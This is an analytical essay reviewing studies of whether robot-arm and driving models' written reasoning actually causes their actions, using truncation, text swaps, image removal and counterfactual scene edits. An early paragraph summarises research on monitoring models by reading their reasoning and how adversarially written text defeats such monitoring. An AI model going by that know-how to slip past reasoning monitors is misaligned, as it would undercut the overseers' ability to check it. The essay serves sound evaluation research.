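In one popular test, researchers add a hint to a question and mark the model's reasoning as unfaithful if the model follows the hint without mentioning it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. One of the paper's checks replaces the reasoning with an ellipsis. If the answer changes, the reasoning contributed to it, even though it omitted another cause. A delivery robot that brakes for both a pedestrian and a red light, but mentions only the pedestrian, could fail the hint test and pass the ellipsis check. Its rationale would be incomplete, but an operator could still learn something from it.

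*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over whether people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning. Emmons and colleagues argue that if a model cannot solve a task without writing out its reasoning, the necessary computation must appear in the text, where a monitor can read it. Shiromani and Richter find that when an adversary can write to the text directly, monitoring fails on the inputs where no other defence remains. A driving network seldom meets Emmons and colleagues' condition, because it can usually plan a path without writing anything.

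### Cutting a robot arm's reasoning short

A robot's action consists of numbers, so a test can measure how far the action moves as well as whether it changes. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, did this for a robot arm whose policy writes a series of reasoning steps before each action, including a plan, the current subtask, the next movement and the visible objects. They cut the text off after step i, forced the policy to output an action Aᵢ immediately, and compared it with the action A that followed the complete text:

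AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two actions' numbers. Duan and colleagues call this distance action faithfulness and interpret a large value as a sign that the action depends heavily on the remaining text.

One question was whether a faster version of the policy still used its reasoning. The original took about 5.0 seconds per step. The faster version reuses text from the previous step and generates the new text and the action in parallel, which takes about 2.2 seconds. An asynchronous version acts without waiting for the new text and takes about 0.7 seconds.

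On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, the faster version had similar action faithfulness to the original after most reasoning steps, but scored slightly lower when the cut removed the list of visible objects. The asynchronous version generally scored lower than both, yet it completed 77.5 per cent of its tasks, compared with 70.3 per cent for the original. A developer who looked only at task success would have missed the asynchronous version's weaker link between reasoning and action.

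The measure is harder to interpret because action faithfulness was notably low when the policy wrote no reasoning, meaning that the action without text was close to the action with complete text. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the model they started from, OpenVLA, which acts without writing reasoning. Their training always gave the policy complete reasoning, so it had not seen text that broke off halfway. Some of the larger distances after partial text may therefore come from the unfamiliar interruption rather than the loss of useful content. The measure has no paraphrase or other control to separate the two.

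The faster version generates text and action in parallel, and each action depends on the text from the previous step. An engineer should therefore edit that earlier text, because the text generated alongside an action cannot have caused it. A reader will seldom notice this lag, because only 8.4 per cent of the plan changes from one step to the next in a set of 1,110 recorded episodes. The lag matters when something happens suddenly. If a pedestrian stepped out in front of a delivery robot that worked this way, its new text might mention the pedestrian while its action still followed from the previous text.

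### Reasoning that helps in training but not at run time

Writing out reasoning takes time, so developers want its benefits without generating it at every step. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) tried several ways to do this in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*. In one, they removed the reasoning from a random share of the training examples, so the trained policy could run with or without generating reasoning.

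On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, a policy that always wrote its reasoning succeeded 90.8 per cent of the time. The policy trained with some of the reasoning removed succeeded 89.4 per cent of the time without writing any. Another policy, which learned to write reasoning before it learned to act, beat a standard policy by 5.4 percentage points without writing any at run time. Adding meaningless tokens to give the network more computation lowered performance by 3.8 points on average. The main benefit on this benchmark seems to have come from learning the content of the reasoning, which improved the network's internal representation of the scene.

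The reasoning therefore helped in training, but the robot didn't need it at run time. An engineer who deleted it and saw no loss of performance might wrongly conclude that it had never been useful. The result also wouldn't show that the policy ignores its text, because the policy could use the text when it is there and manage without it when it isn't. Chen and colleagues' policy is still suitable for a deletion test, since its training included missing text and deletion should not disrupt it. Adding a contrary decision to the text would show whether the policy follows the text when it is present.

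Policies like this also create a problem for investigators. Suppose an operator turns off the delivery robot's text output to make it respond about three times faster. After an incident, an engineer turns the text back on, replays the stored images and gets "I stopped because a pedestrian was about to cross". The same network produced this explanation, but only after the robot had stopped, so the explanation is a post-hoc rationale.

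Writing the reasoning at run time did improve performance on more varied tasks with a real robot arm, from the BridgeData V2 test environment. Without it, the policy more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Chen and colleagues suspect that LIBERO-90 is narrow enough for a network to memorise the reasoning. A delivery robot meets more variety than either benchmark, so its developers cannot assume the LIBERO-90 result applies.

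### Naming the wrong object

Trinh and colleagues tested whether a robot arm acts on the objects named in its reasoning. Their policy, DeepThinkVLA, receives a camera image and an instruction such as "turn on the stove", writes a short chain of reasoning, and outputs ten actions before it reasons again. The researchers replaced every object name in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so that "stove" always became "cream cheese box".

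The experiment used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks that all take place in one scene. The image doesn't show which task the robot should do, so the goal can come only from language. The robot attempted each task 60 times under each of four conditions.

| Condition | Instruction | Reasoning | Success compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | Correct | – |
| B | Correct | Wrong object | −20.8 points |
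| C | Wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | −85.8 points |
| D | Wrong object | Correct | −38.0 points |

The figure for C adds two numbers that Trinh and colleagues report, the 47.8 points that correct reasoning recovered and the 38.0 points still missing. Correct reasoning therefore recovered about 56 per cent of the loss. All ten tasks improved, as the researchers had predicted before running condition D. They had also predicted that D would be only 5 to 15 points below A, so the reasoning had less influence than they expected.

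The recovery in D is better evidence than the damage in B. The damage might only reflect confusion, since almost any strange text might disrupt a robot, and most of the substituted names referred to objects that were not in the scene. But confusion cannot explain why a robot would carry out a specific task, such as turning on the stove. In D, the reasoning was the only input that still named the right task, so the robot must have used its content.

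The instruction still had more influence than the reasoning. The robot did 17.2 points better with a correct instruction and wrong reasoning than with a wrong instruction and correct reasoning. Inserting the text may also have had a small effect regardless of its content. When the researchers reinserted the policy's own unedited reasoning in one situation, the next action changed by up to 0.024, about a quarter of its largest movement component. They did not measure whether this affected task success. If it lowered success, part of the 20.8-point loss in B came from the insertion, and the recovery in D would have been larger without it.

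*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about the same policy. Removing the reasoning changed the gripper's commands in 18.6 per cent of action sequences, and replacing it with gibberish changed them in 22.2 per cent. Reversing the stated choice, for example by changing "grasp" to "release", changed them in 18.8 per cent, fewer than gibberish did, and moved the arm's approach by only −0.1 millimetres (confidence interval −1.4 to 1.1). The actions depended on normal text being present, but reversing its meaning did not shift them in the corresponding direction.

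Both findings can be true. In LIBERO-Goal the image does not reveal the goal, so the policy has to get it from language. It may not need language to decide when to close the gripper, because the image shows where the gripper is. If so, one sentence can be partly faithful, because the object it names affects the action but the grip it describes does not. An engineer should therefore edit each claim separately and report each result.

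Policies also differ in how much they rely on text relative to other inputs. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier test in which researchers gave policies reasoning for one task and an instruction for another. One policy, GraspVLA, completed the task in its reasoning 94.2 per cent of the time and never completed the one in its instruction.

### Training a driving model without its reasoning

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) make the most extensive case against a driving model's reasoning. They built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 samples from recorded human driving. Each sample contains camera images of the current scene and text giving the vehicle's ego state, its history over the past three seconds, and a navigation point to head for. A model trained on DriveMind writes an analysis of the scene and a driving decision, then gives positions and speeds for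 the next three seconds.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote most of the reasoning for the training samples. It was given the path the human driver went on to take, but was told to write as if it were predicting it. The training text therefore consists of post-hoc rationales, much like the text used to train Foutter and colleagues' planner. People checked about 5,000 samples and had only two rewritten, which shows that the text fits the drives but not that it gives the drivers' reasons.

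Song and colleagues trained separate versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a seven-billion-parameter model, leaving some of the information out of each. They scored each version from 0 to 100 in two ways. The open-loop score compares the model's planned path with the human driver's. The closed-loop score measures how well the model drives in a simulation where other road users do not react to it, with points deducted for collisions, poor progress and other faults. The table gives results for three-second plans.

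| Version | Closed-loop score | Open-loop score | Path error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version, with reasoning | 92.38 | 92.56 | 0.33 |
| No reasoning | 92.60 | 92.58 | 0.33 |
| No reasoning or images | 92.54 | 92.92 | 0.32 |
| Reasoning, but no history | 87.93 | 82.82 | 0.78 |
| Reasoning, but no history or ego state | 81.32 | 57.70 | 2.04 |
| Reasoning, but no history, ego state or navigation | 79.19 | 54.56 | 2.26 |

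A model without cameras did as well as the full version, including in the scenarios that Song and colleagues classed as hard. It could not detect a red light or a pedestrian, so it must have taken the shortcut of extrapolating from the car's recent movement and its navigation point. A model without cameras should not be able to score 92.54, so the result also exposes a weakness in the test scenarios, as Song and colleagues acknowledge.

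Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning is a by-product of training that does not cause the planned path. Their comparison between versions supports only the narrower claim that a model can learn to plan equally well without reasoning. The version with reasoning might still use it, just as Chen and colleagues' robot arm might use text that it can do without. They also did not train a version with images but without reasoning, history, ego state or navigation, which would have shown whether reasoning helps once the shortcut is unavailable.

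The drop in the lower rows also has an innocent explanation. The images show a single moment, which isn't enough to tell whether a car is moving at 5 or 15 metres per second. Without either the car's speed or its history, a model can't predict where the car will be in three seconds, however well it reasons. Ego state is a legitimate input, and a good driving model should do worse without it.

### Swapping the driving decision

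Song and colleagues then replaced the driving decision in the finished model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scenario, kept the images, and let the model continue to its plan. The closed-loop score fell only from 92.38 to 92.17, and the open-loop score from 92.56 to 92.39. Replacing the images with a contradictory scene also had little effect, with a closed-loop score of 92.27.

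If the model always carried out its written decision, swapping in incompatible decisions would have caused many bad plans and lowered these scores. The swap is therefore good evidence that the text doesn't fully control the plan. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because the path could change without changing the score.

The open-loop score is especially coarse. A three-second plan counts as a miss only if some point lies more than 6 metres from the human driver's path, and misses are allowed in up to 30 per cent of a scenario's time steps. Suppose a car is travelling at 5 metres per second on the human driver's path, and the swapped decision makes it brake at 1 metre per second squared. After three seconds it will be ½ × 1 × 3² = 4.5 metres behind, which is within the 6-metre limit. The score could therefore stay the same even though the text made the car brake, which an operator would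 want to know.

Song and colleagues report only scores for this test, not the distances between the original and edited paths, and they have no paraphrase control. They replaced only the final decision and left the analysis of lanes, lights and pedestrians in place, so the plan may have followed the part of the text that still fitted the scene. An engineer repeating the test should measure the distances between the paths and also replace the whole text.

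### How much attention the plan pays to the reasoning

For the remaining tests, the researchers mostly used a version with additional reinforcement learning. The training reward gave 90 per cent of its weight to accurate positions and speeds and the rest to correct formatting. Song and colleagues intended this training to strengthen the link between reasoning and plan, but the reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

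They measured how the network divided its attention while generating the plan. The table shows the shares at three depths in the network.

| What the plan attends to | Early layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 2.47% | 2.51% | 1.82% |
| Ego state, history and navigation | 11.52% | 17.93% | 26.97% |
| Reasoning | 17.11% | 21.12% | 19.37% |

The rest went to other text. While the network was writing its reasoning, by contrast, the share for images rose from 2.91 per cent in the early layer to 11.52 per cent in the final one. This suggests that the network uses the images more when it describes the scene than when it plans.

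Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning and planning are almost entirely disconnected, but the table doesn't support such a strong claim. The reasoning received more attention than the ego state, history and navigation in the early and middle layers, and still had nearly a fifth of the total in the final layer. The shares also depend on how long each part is. Attention is weak evidence about causes in either direction, because a network can attend to words that don't affect its output, or get a decisive fact from a single word.

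### False speeds and mirrored histories

The last two tests leave the text alone and falsify the information about the car's movement. In the first, the researchers add a false sideways speed to the ego state, equal to a small fraction δ of the car's real speed v. They then measure how far the end of the planned path moves. Dividing this shift by the distance that the false speed would carry the car in the planning time T gives the relative intervention degree (RID):

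RID = shift / (δ × v × T)

For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, a 10 per cent offset is a sideways speed of 1 metre per second, which implies a shift of 3 metres over three seconds. If the plan's endpoint moves 6 metres, the RID is 6 / 3 = 2. The RID is 0 if the endpoint does not move and 1 if it moves exactly as far as the false speed implies. The researchers averaged the results over 300 scenarios.

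| Sideways offset | Mean shift (m) | Mean RID |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 6% | 2.17 | 1.47 |
| 8% | 3.75 | 2.04 |
| 10% | 5.89 | 2.17 |
| 30% | 15.46 | 2.04 |

A model that checked its stated speed against the images might correct a false reading, but an RID of 1 is defensible, since a car that is drifting sideways needs a different plan. Values around 2 are harder to defend because the model overreacts. The formula could account for some of this, since it magnifies small shifts at low speeds. At 0.5 metres per second, a 10 per cent offset implies a shift of only 15 centimetres, so a shift of 60 centimetres gives an RID of 4. But low speeds can't explain the mean shift of 5.89 metres. If the model hadn't overreacted, the cars would have had to average nearly 20 metres per second, about 70 kilometres an hour, to produce that shift, which is unlikely in scenarios full of crossings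 and traffic lights.

GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model that was not trained on DriveMind, had an RID of 1.35 at the 10 per cent offset, so the problem is not limited to one small model.

A model that is sensitive to ego state may still act on its text. Suppose the delivery robot's text determines whether it stops, while its ego state determines where its path begins and in which direction. A false sideways speed will shift every path, but changing "I am stopping" to "I am driving on" will still make the robot go. To separate the two influences, an engineer can run all four combinations of true or false ego state and original or contrary text. She can then measure how far each change moves the path, and whether the text matters more when the ego state is ambiguous.

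The second test comes closer to this by making the written reasons and the plan conflict. Song and colleagues kept the car's current ego state but mirrored the sideways part of its history, so that a car that had been moving left appeared to have been moving right. The model still wrote correct reasons for turning left, but then planned a right turn. They inspected the outputs by hand and found such a contradiction in every sample they tested.

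This result is the paper's best evidence that the reasoning does not control the plan. The text said to turn left but the path went the other way, a mismatch that even a coarse score would detect. The mirrored history is an unnatural input because it conflicts with both the current ego state and the images, so the result may overstate how often the reasoning and the plan disagree in ordinary driving. Even with this input, a model whose plan depended mainly on its stated decision would have turned left.

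Better descriptions of the scene did not solve the problem. Song and colleagues trained two more versions with a reward for mentioning the traffic lights, signs, vehicles and pedestrians that mattered. After training, the text mentioned more than 70 per cent of them on average, but the RIDs were still 1.99 and 1.61 with a 10 per cent sideways offset. Some driving models may not have this fault, since Alpamayo responded to the meaning of inserted text in Nguyen and colleagues' simulations.

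The mirrored histories also show that unfaithful reasoning can be informative. The model's text described the scene correctly, even though it was wrong about why the car planned to turn right. Software that compared the stated direction with the planned one could have stopped the car before it turned. This safeguard fails when the text and the path are wrong in the same way. If the false history had also led the model to write "turn right", neither the comparison nor an edit to the text would have revealed that the car should have turned left.

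## Changing the scene to test the stated cause

To find out whether the pedestrian caused the delivery robot to stop, an engineer has to remove the pedestrian from the scene and let the robot decide again. Editing the rationale cannot show this.

### Removing one factor at a time

The engineer loads the stored pictures and ego state as before, but this time she edits the pictures and lets the network write its own text:

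- She replays the unedited scene with several random seeds, to see how much the planned path varies by itself.
- She erases the pedestrian, the factor that the rationale cites, from every picture the network receives, and compares the new path with the old ones.
- She restores the pedestrian and changes something the rationale does not cite. She might turn the red light green, or erase a parked van.

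If the robot drives on when the pedestrian is removed from the scene, the pedestrian contributed to the stop. If it drives on when only the light is changed to green, the rationale is missing a cause. Erasing the van should not change the decision. If it does, either the van mattered or the editing itself disturbs the network.

The engineer should also test the robot's first decision to brake, while the ego state still shows a steady 1.5 metres per second. The robot began to brake at 12.50 seconds, so by 13.00 seconds the ego state shows falling speed. If she erases the pedestrian only then, a network that tends to continue what it was doing will keep braking, even if the pedestrian caused it to start braking.

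Varying the pedestrian and the traffic light gives four scenes. The table shows what the robot would do in each, depending on what its policy responds to.

| Scene | Pedestrian only | Red light only | Either one | Both together | Neither (habit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, red light | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Pedestrian, green light | Stops | Goes | Stops | Goes | Stops |
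| No pedestrian, red light | Goes | Stops | Stops | Goes | Stops |
| No pedestrian, green light | Goes | Goes | Goes | Goes | Stops |

All five policies stop in the first scene, the one that occurred. The explanation "I stopped because a pedestrian was about to cross" is faithful for the first policy, false for the second and the last, and incomplete for the other two.

The "both together" column shows why the engineer must also change something the rationale does not cite. When she erases the pedestrian, the robot drives on, so the rationale seems to pass. She learns that the light was just as necessary only when she turns it green and the robot drives on again.

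### Two causes that would each have been enough

The "either one" policy is harder to test. Erasing the pedestrian changes nothing because the light is still red, and turning the light green changes nothing because the pedestrian is still there. An engineer who ended the test there would conclude that neither mattered and that the robot always stops. The "either one" policy differs from a policy of always stopping only in the fourth scene, where she removes both the pedestrian and the red light.

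When a red light and a pedestrian would each be enough to make a robot stop, philosophers call the stop overdetermined. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, proposed a definition of actual causation (what caused one particular event) that covers such cases. Roughly, a factor is a cause if removing it would change the outcome under some permitted setting of the other factors. If the light is set to green, removing the pedestrian makes the robot go, so the pedestrian is a cause. If the pedestrian is absent, changing the light from red to green also makes the robot go, so the red light is a cause too. A robot that stops out of habit stops in every setting, so neither factor is a cause of its stopping.

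Halpern later tightened the definition so that the tester may hold other factors only at the values they really had. Because the light really was red, the pedestrian alone no longer qualifies as a cause. The cause is now the smallest set of factors whose joint change alters the outcome, which here is the pedestrian and the red light together. If the set didn't have to be the smallest, a tester could add a litter bin to the pair and call all three a cause. The pedestrian is a cause under the earlier version and part of a cause under the later one, but the tester runs the same experiment for both.

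Each candidate factor can be present or absent, so ten factors give 1,024 possible scenes. Instead of testing them all, the engineer can first remove each factor on its own, then each of the 45 pairs, and stop when the action changes. She can also remove all ten and restore each one by itself to see whether any single factor is enough to produce the original action.

She should record the robot's whole path as well as whether it stopped. Suppose the robot braked for the pedestrian at 12.50 seconds and, without the pedestrian, would have braked for the red light at 13.20. It stops in both replays, even though the pedestrian caused the original braking and the light was only a backup. The paths differ, because at 1.5 metres per second the robot stops about a metre further on when the pedestrian is removed.

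### Letting a language model run the experiments

In a replay of stored pictures, the vehicle's own state and the other road users stay as they were, but in a simulator they can respond to the change. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator in AXIS, a system in which a language model runs these tests in place of an engineer.

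Someone asks AXIS a question, such as why a car changed lanes. The language model receives a description of the drive and can send the simulator four kinds of command: add a vehicle, remove one, change how one behaves from a given moment on, or look up what one was doing. After a change, the simulator runs the drive again with the vehicles' own planning software and returns the result. The model can do this up to ten times before it writes its final explanation.

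In one scenario, a car moved to the left lane as another car merged in front of it. The language model DeepSeek-R1 reran the scene with the merge prevented, and the first car stayed in its lane. It then removed the merging car, and again the first car had no need to move. The explanation is post-hoc, but it is based on interventions that changed what the planner did. A language model that only reads a log cannot provide that evidence.

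Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten driving scenarios. Another model, Claude 3.5, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the researchers' account of the causes. Access to the simulator raised all five models' average scores by 0.23 to 0.64 points. However, the comparison is biased in favor of AXIS because the researchers reported the best-scoring round of questioning, and correctness was one of the scores used to select it. The smaller gains could come from this selection or from chance, since the standard errors ranged from about 0.2 to 0.3 points.

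Good experiments also don't guarantee a good summary. In later rounds, one model, Llama 3.3, tended to remove a vehicle it had not tested before and then base its whole explanation on that last result. An engineer who uses such a system should read the list of runs alongside the explanation.

The planners in these tests received positions and speeds as numbers, so removing a car left no trace in their input. A VLA needs images, which the simulator has to render, so Nguyen and colleagues' warning about unfamiliar simulated scenes also applies here.

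### Asking driving models what matters in a scene

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tested whether driving models can tell which objects in a real street scene affect the car. They sorted visible objects into three groups:

- An object is active if the car would be moving differently had the object been absent for the past two seconds. A green light is active for a car that is driving through it.
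- An object is dormant if it has no effect now but could have one within half a second, after a single realistic change. A pedestrian at the kerb who is moving towards the road is dormant until the car has to respond.
- A distractor is visible but neither active nor dormant, such as a car parked well out of the way.

The formula for "active" removes one object at a time, so it fails when a decision has more than one sufficient cause. If the pedestrian and the red light would each have stopped the car, the formula counts neither as active. The researchers' labelling instructions differ here and keep both objects when each independently constrains the car, which is the more sensible rule.

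The scenes come from nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, drew a graph of each scene, linking objects to the car and to one another. People reviewed all 3,189 graphs and corrected 46 per cent of them. Nine in ten corrections changed an object's status, most often from cause to distractor, so even a capable model had repeatedly treated objects as causes because they were visible.

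People agreed with one another much better. Two annotators independently labelled 50 scenes and reached a kappa of 0.81 on the three groups. Their kappa was only 0.63 on whether an object was dormant, a judgement that often depends on guessing a pedestrian's intentions.

Chembu and colleagues produced 7,285 questions from 815 of these scenes. Some ask what is constraining the car now, some ask what would happen if the light turned red, and some ask whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. An independent annotator audited 365 questions and disagreed with three of the answers.

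These answers describe what people who studied the recording thought had influenced a human driver. A correct answer therefore shows that the model understands the scene, but not that it can report the causes of its own decisions.

### What the models got right

Ten driving models and three general-purpose models were tested. About 83 per cent of the questions were yes-or-no and the rest had four options, so random guessing would average 45.8 per cent. The best model, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason 2, scored 70.6 per cent, and four of the 13 scored below chance. Poor formatting explains some of the low scores, because the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong. For this reason, ORION scored zero on the multiple-choice questions, but it scored 68.7 per cent on the yes-or-no ones.

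In one type of question, which resembles a check on a rationale, the model has to reject the claim that a conspicuous but irrelevant object caused the car's behaviour. Nine of the 13 models did worse than chance on these questions. The models averaged 54.0 per cent on questions about whether a single object would have been enough to produce the behaviour, and 57.5 per cent on questions about whether removing one would have changed it. Both kinds are yes-or-no questions, so these averages are barely above guessing.

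On questions about two independent causes of the same behaviour, the strongest models did badly, with 28.9 per cent for Cosmos-Reason 2, while SimLingo, one of the weakest overall, scored 72.5 per cent. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the weak models habitually answer "no", which is often correct on these questions. But SimLingo scored only 24.0 per cent on questions about removing a distractor, where the right answer is normally "no", which points to a habit of answering "yes" instead. If a model has either habit, a high score on the two-cause questions is not evidence that it can reason about joint causes.

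Training a model to drive usually lowered its score. Alpamayo 1.5, which was built from a Cosmos-Reason model, scored 33.7 points lower than Cosmos-Reason 2. The researchers suggest this is partly because its training rewarded agreement between its reasoning and its path, which tied the text to ordinary driving. If they are right, training other planners for consistency, as Foutter and colleagues did with their critic, Pinocchio, could have the same effect. But the suggestion rests on a comparison of three models, and nobody retrained any of them with a different reward.

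### Answers and paths

The benchmark also has 1,000 reference paths, which show how the car might have driven if the scene had been different. Nobody can record such a drive, so a language model placed the points of each path one by one while software checked for collisions and impossible movements. The driving models received the original pictures and a question with a changed premise, then planned a path. The table shows seven of these models.

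| Model | Questions right | Path error in the unchanged scene (m) | Paths that ignored the premise | Paths that changed in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImpromptuVLA | 69.3% | 1.27 | 23.0% | 15.0% |
| OpenREAD | 63.8% | 3.97 | 42.9% | 10.2% |
| ORION | 57.3% | 8.10 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 0.68 | 42.0% | 20.1% |
| RecogDrive | 54.3% | 1.19 | 89.0% | 3.9% |
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 2.91 | 17.5% | 48.7% |
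| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 1.31 | 34.0% | 16.8% |

WiseAD responded best to changed premises, although it answered fewer than 40% of questions correctly. Some of the other models kept almost the same path, and others swerved or braked far more than the change required.

Across all 13 models, the correlation between correct answers and path error in unchanged scenes was −0.1, and Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and planning are decoupled. But with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The correlation also compares different models, some of which have better software for producing paths, so it can't show whether any one model's text influences its path.

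A more basic limit is that the counterfactuals are given only in words. When a model is told to suppose that the light was red, the cameras still show a green one. ORION ignored nearly every such premise, but it might well stop at a real red light, because Nguyen and colleagues had found that its path and text both follow the images. Trusting the cameras over a sentence is arguably the right behaviour for a vehicle on the road. The path test therefore measures whether a model can act on a hypothetical description, not whether red lights cause it to stop.

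The researchers also ran a small test in which they replaced the models' reasoning with other text. They used four models and a single scene, a car accelerating through a green light. The inserted texts called for fast acceleration, a left turn, a right turn, an emergency stop at a red light, and caution because of a pedestrian. None of these texts noticeably changed any model's path while the models had the camera images. When the researchers hid the images, OpenREAD's paths began to follow the text, and they followed it more clearly when the researchers also hid its movement history. Alpamayo 1.5's paths never responded to the text. The two general-purpose models produced unusable paths without images.

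One scene cannot show how a model drives in general, and the result for Alpamayo 1.5 conflicts with that of Nguyen and colleagues, who found that inserted text changed the model's path according to what the text said. As they warned, their simulator may have exaggerated the influence of text, but that doesn't fully explain the conflict, because in the probe the text had no effect on Alpamayo even when the model had no other information to use. OpenREAD's response confirms that the inserted text reached the part of that model that plans the path. The probe doesn't confirm this for Alpamayo, so the text may have been inserted incorrectly.

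### Painting hazards into the picture

Foutter and colleagues took 66 scenes from their German recordings and used an image generator to add one hazard to the forward camera view of each, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. A planner then produced text and a path for both the original and the edited scene.

Gemini judged the results using both pictures, both outputs and a comparison of the two paths, and had to find the hazard itself. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for the text, the path, and whether the text and path responded to the hazard consistently. Only a 2 counted as a success. The published percentages imply the following numbers of scenes.

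| Planner | Text identified the hazard | Path reacted to it | Consistent response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the critic | 12 of 66 (18.2%) | 21 of 66 (31.8%) | 5 of 66 (7.6%) |
| Trained with the judge reward | 6 of 66 (9.1%) | 14 of 66 (21.2%) | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Trained on path error | 11 of 66 (16.7%) | 16 of 66 (24.2%) | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 of 65 (16.9%) | 10 of 65 (15.4%) | 3 of 65 (4.6%) |

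Foutter and colleagues report that their critic-trained planner was 1.6 times as successful as Alpamayo 1.5 at responding consistently, based on five scenes against three. Two equally good planners with eight successes between them would split them at least this unevenly about seven times in ten, so the test does not support the claim that one is better. The larger gap in the path column, 21 scenes against 10, is stronger evidence that the critic-trained planner reacts to hazards more often.

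In the table, the critic-trained planner's path reacted properly in 21 scenes, but its text clearly identified the hazard in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, the path reacted properly to a hazard that the text didn't clearly identify. The opposite failure occurred in one scene with an added cyclist, where Alpamayo's text called for yielding but its path steered without slowing down.

To find out whether the delivery robot stopped because of the pedestrian it cited at the crossing, an engineer has to remove that pedestrian from the recorded scene and see whether the robot still stops. If she instead adds a pedestrian to a scene and the robot stops, she learns only that pedestrians can make it stop.

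### Explaining a scene without seeing it

The most drastic edit removes the whole image. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) asked 12 vision-language models questions about driving scenes under 17 conditions. The models received the normal image in one condition, a damaged version in 15 (with fog, rain or a failed camera, for example), and only the text of the question in the last.

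The models scored about as well without any image as they did with a clear one. They still described the scene and gave plausible reasons for their answers, all of which they must have invented. Song and colleagues' driving model could similarly plan its path without cameras. When the images were damaged rather than missing, the models rarely mentioned the damage unless asked.

Xie and colleagues trace the high scores largely to the tests. In the dataset they drew their questions from, "going straight" was the correct answer to 78.6 per cent of the questions about the car's next move, so a model could do well by always choosing it. They rebalanced the answers for their own benchmark. The scoring was also weak, because even graders based on GPT models could give high marks to fluent answers that were made up. Some questions may also have raised the scores, because they name the camera and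 give an object's position in the picture, and a model can guess from these what the object is doing.

The delivery robot's engineer can use this test without an image-editing tool. She blanks the cameras, keeps the ego state and has the network write its rationale. If it still writes "I stopped because a pedestrian was about to cross", the sentence doesn't depend on seeing a pedestrian. The models in the study were answering questions rather than driving, and they date from January 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Passing the test shows only that the network doesn't mention a pedestrian when the camera images are blank. It could still mention a visible pedestrian who had no effect on the stop.

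### How realistic an edited scene must be

An edited scene is realistic enough if the network processes it like any other scene, apart from the effect of the factor being tested. The scene does not have to look natural to a person. Looking natural is also not enough, because a person may miss a leftover shadow from which the network still detects a pedestrian, or a faint blur that disrupts the network's processing.

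To test whether a pedestrian caused a decision, the engineer has to erase the pedestrian from every camera and every earlier frame, along with any shadows and reflections, because leftover evidence can make a real cause look irrelevant. Foutter and colleagues kept their edits small and chose hazards that could plausibly follow from the previous two seconds, but they added each hazard only to the forward camera's image. A network that also uses earlier frames would receive an image of a fallen cyclist who doesn't appear in those frames. This conflict may explain some of the low scores in their test, and they treat the results as a rough indication because none of the planners had trained on generated images.

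Damage from the editing has the opposite effect and can make an irrelevant factor look like a cause. The remedy resembles the paraphrase control for edited text. The engineer erases a patch of the same size that contains nothing important, such as a stretch of wall, and subtracts its effect:

effect of the pedestrian = d(pedestrian erased) − d(wall patch erased)

Here d is again the distance between the original path and the new one. She can also paint the pedestrian back in with the same tool. If that doesn't make the robot stop again, the tool has changed something else. Foutter and colleagues inserted only hazards, so their test lacks a comparable edit that inserts a harmless object.

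Sometimes a smaller change makes a better test than removing the pedestrian. The robot claims the pedestrian was about to cross, so the engineer can keep the pedestrian but turn them to walk along the pavement. If the robot still stops, it may be responding to any person near the kerb, in which case "about to cross" is the unfaithful part of its explanation.

She also has to decide what else should change. When Chembu and colleagues edit an object, they also change whatever that object controls. If they turn a red light green, the car waiting at it drives off, but a car that is responding to something out of view stays where it is. This is the right approach for predicting what would have happened on the street. To find out whether the robot's policy uses the light itself, the engineer should instead hold the other cars still. Otherwise, a robot that follows the traffic would drive on even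 if it never detected the light.

Changing one thing in a scene and keeping everything else the same can produce scenes that seldom occur, such as a queue of cars waiting at a green light. If the robot behaves oddly in such a scene, the engineer can stage the four scenes on a closed course with a dummy pedestrian and a working signal. The images will have no editing faults, and the ego state will respond as it does on the street. But the staged crossing will differ from the original in lighting, traffic and the robot's approach, so the results will show how the robot usually decides, and only indirectly why it stopped that day.

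## Looking inside the policy network

Suppose rewriting the delivery robot's sentence about the pedestrian does not change its path, but erasing the pedestrian from the pictures does. The engineer still can't tell why the robot stopped. The network may have recognised a pedestrian, and this may have led both to the braking and to the sentence. The rationale would then be faithful, even though the text had no influence on the path. But the network may brake for any upright object at the kerb, or the path may have changed because the editing tool disturbed the pictures in some other way.

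To tell these possibilities apart, she can examine the network's activations, the numbers that each layer calculates and passes to the next. This requires full access to the network, which an outside investigator may not get.

### Saliency maps and attention weights

A saliency map is a heat map over the input picture that marks the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. One method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Another blurs one patch at a time and measures how much the output changes. If the delivery robot's map is brightest over the pedestrian, the robot may have braked for the pedestrian, but the map doesn't prove it.

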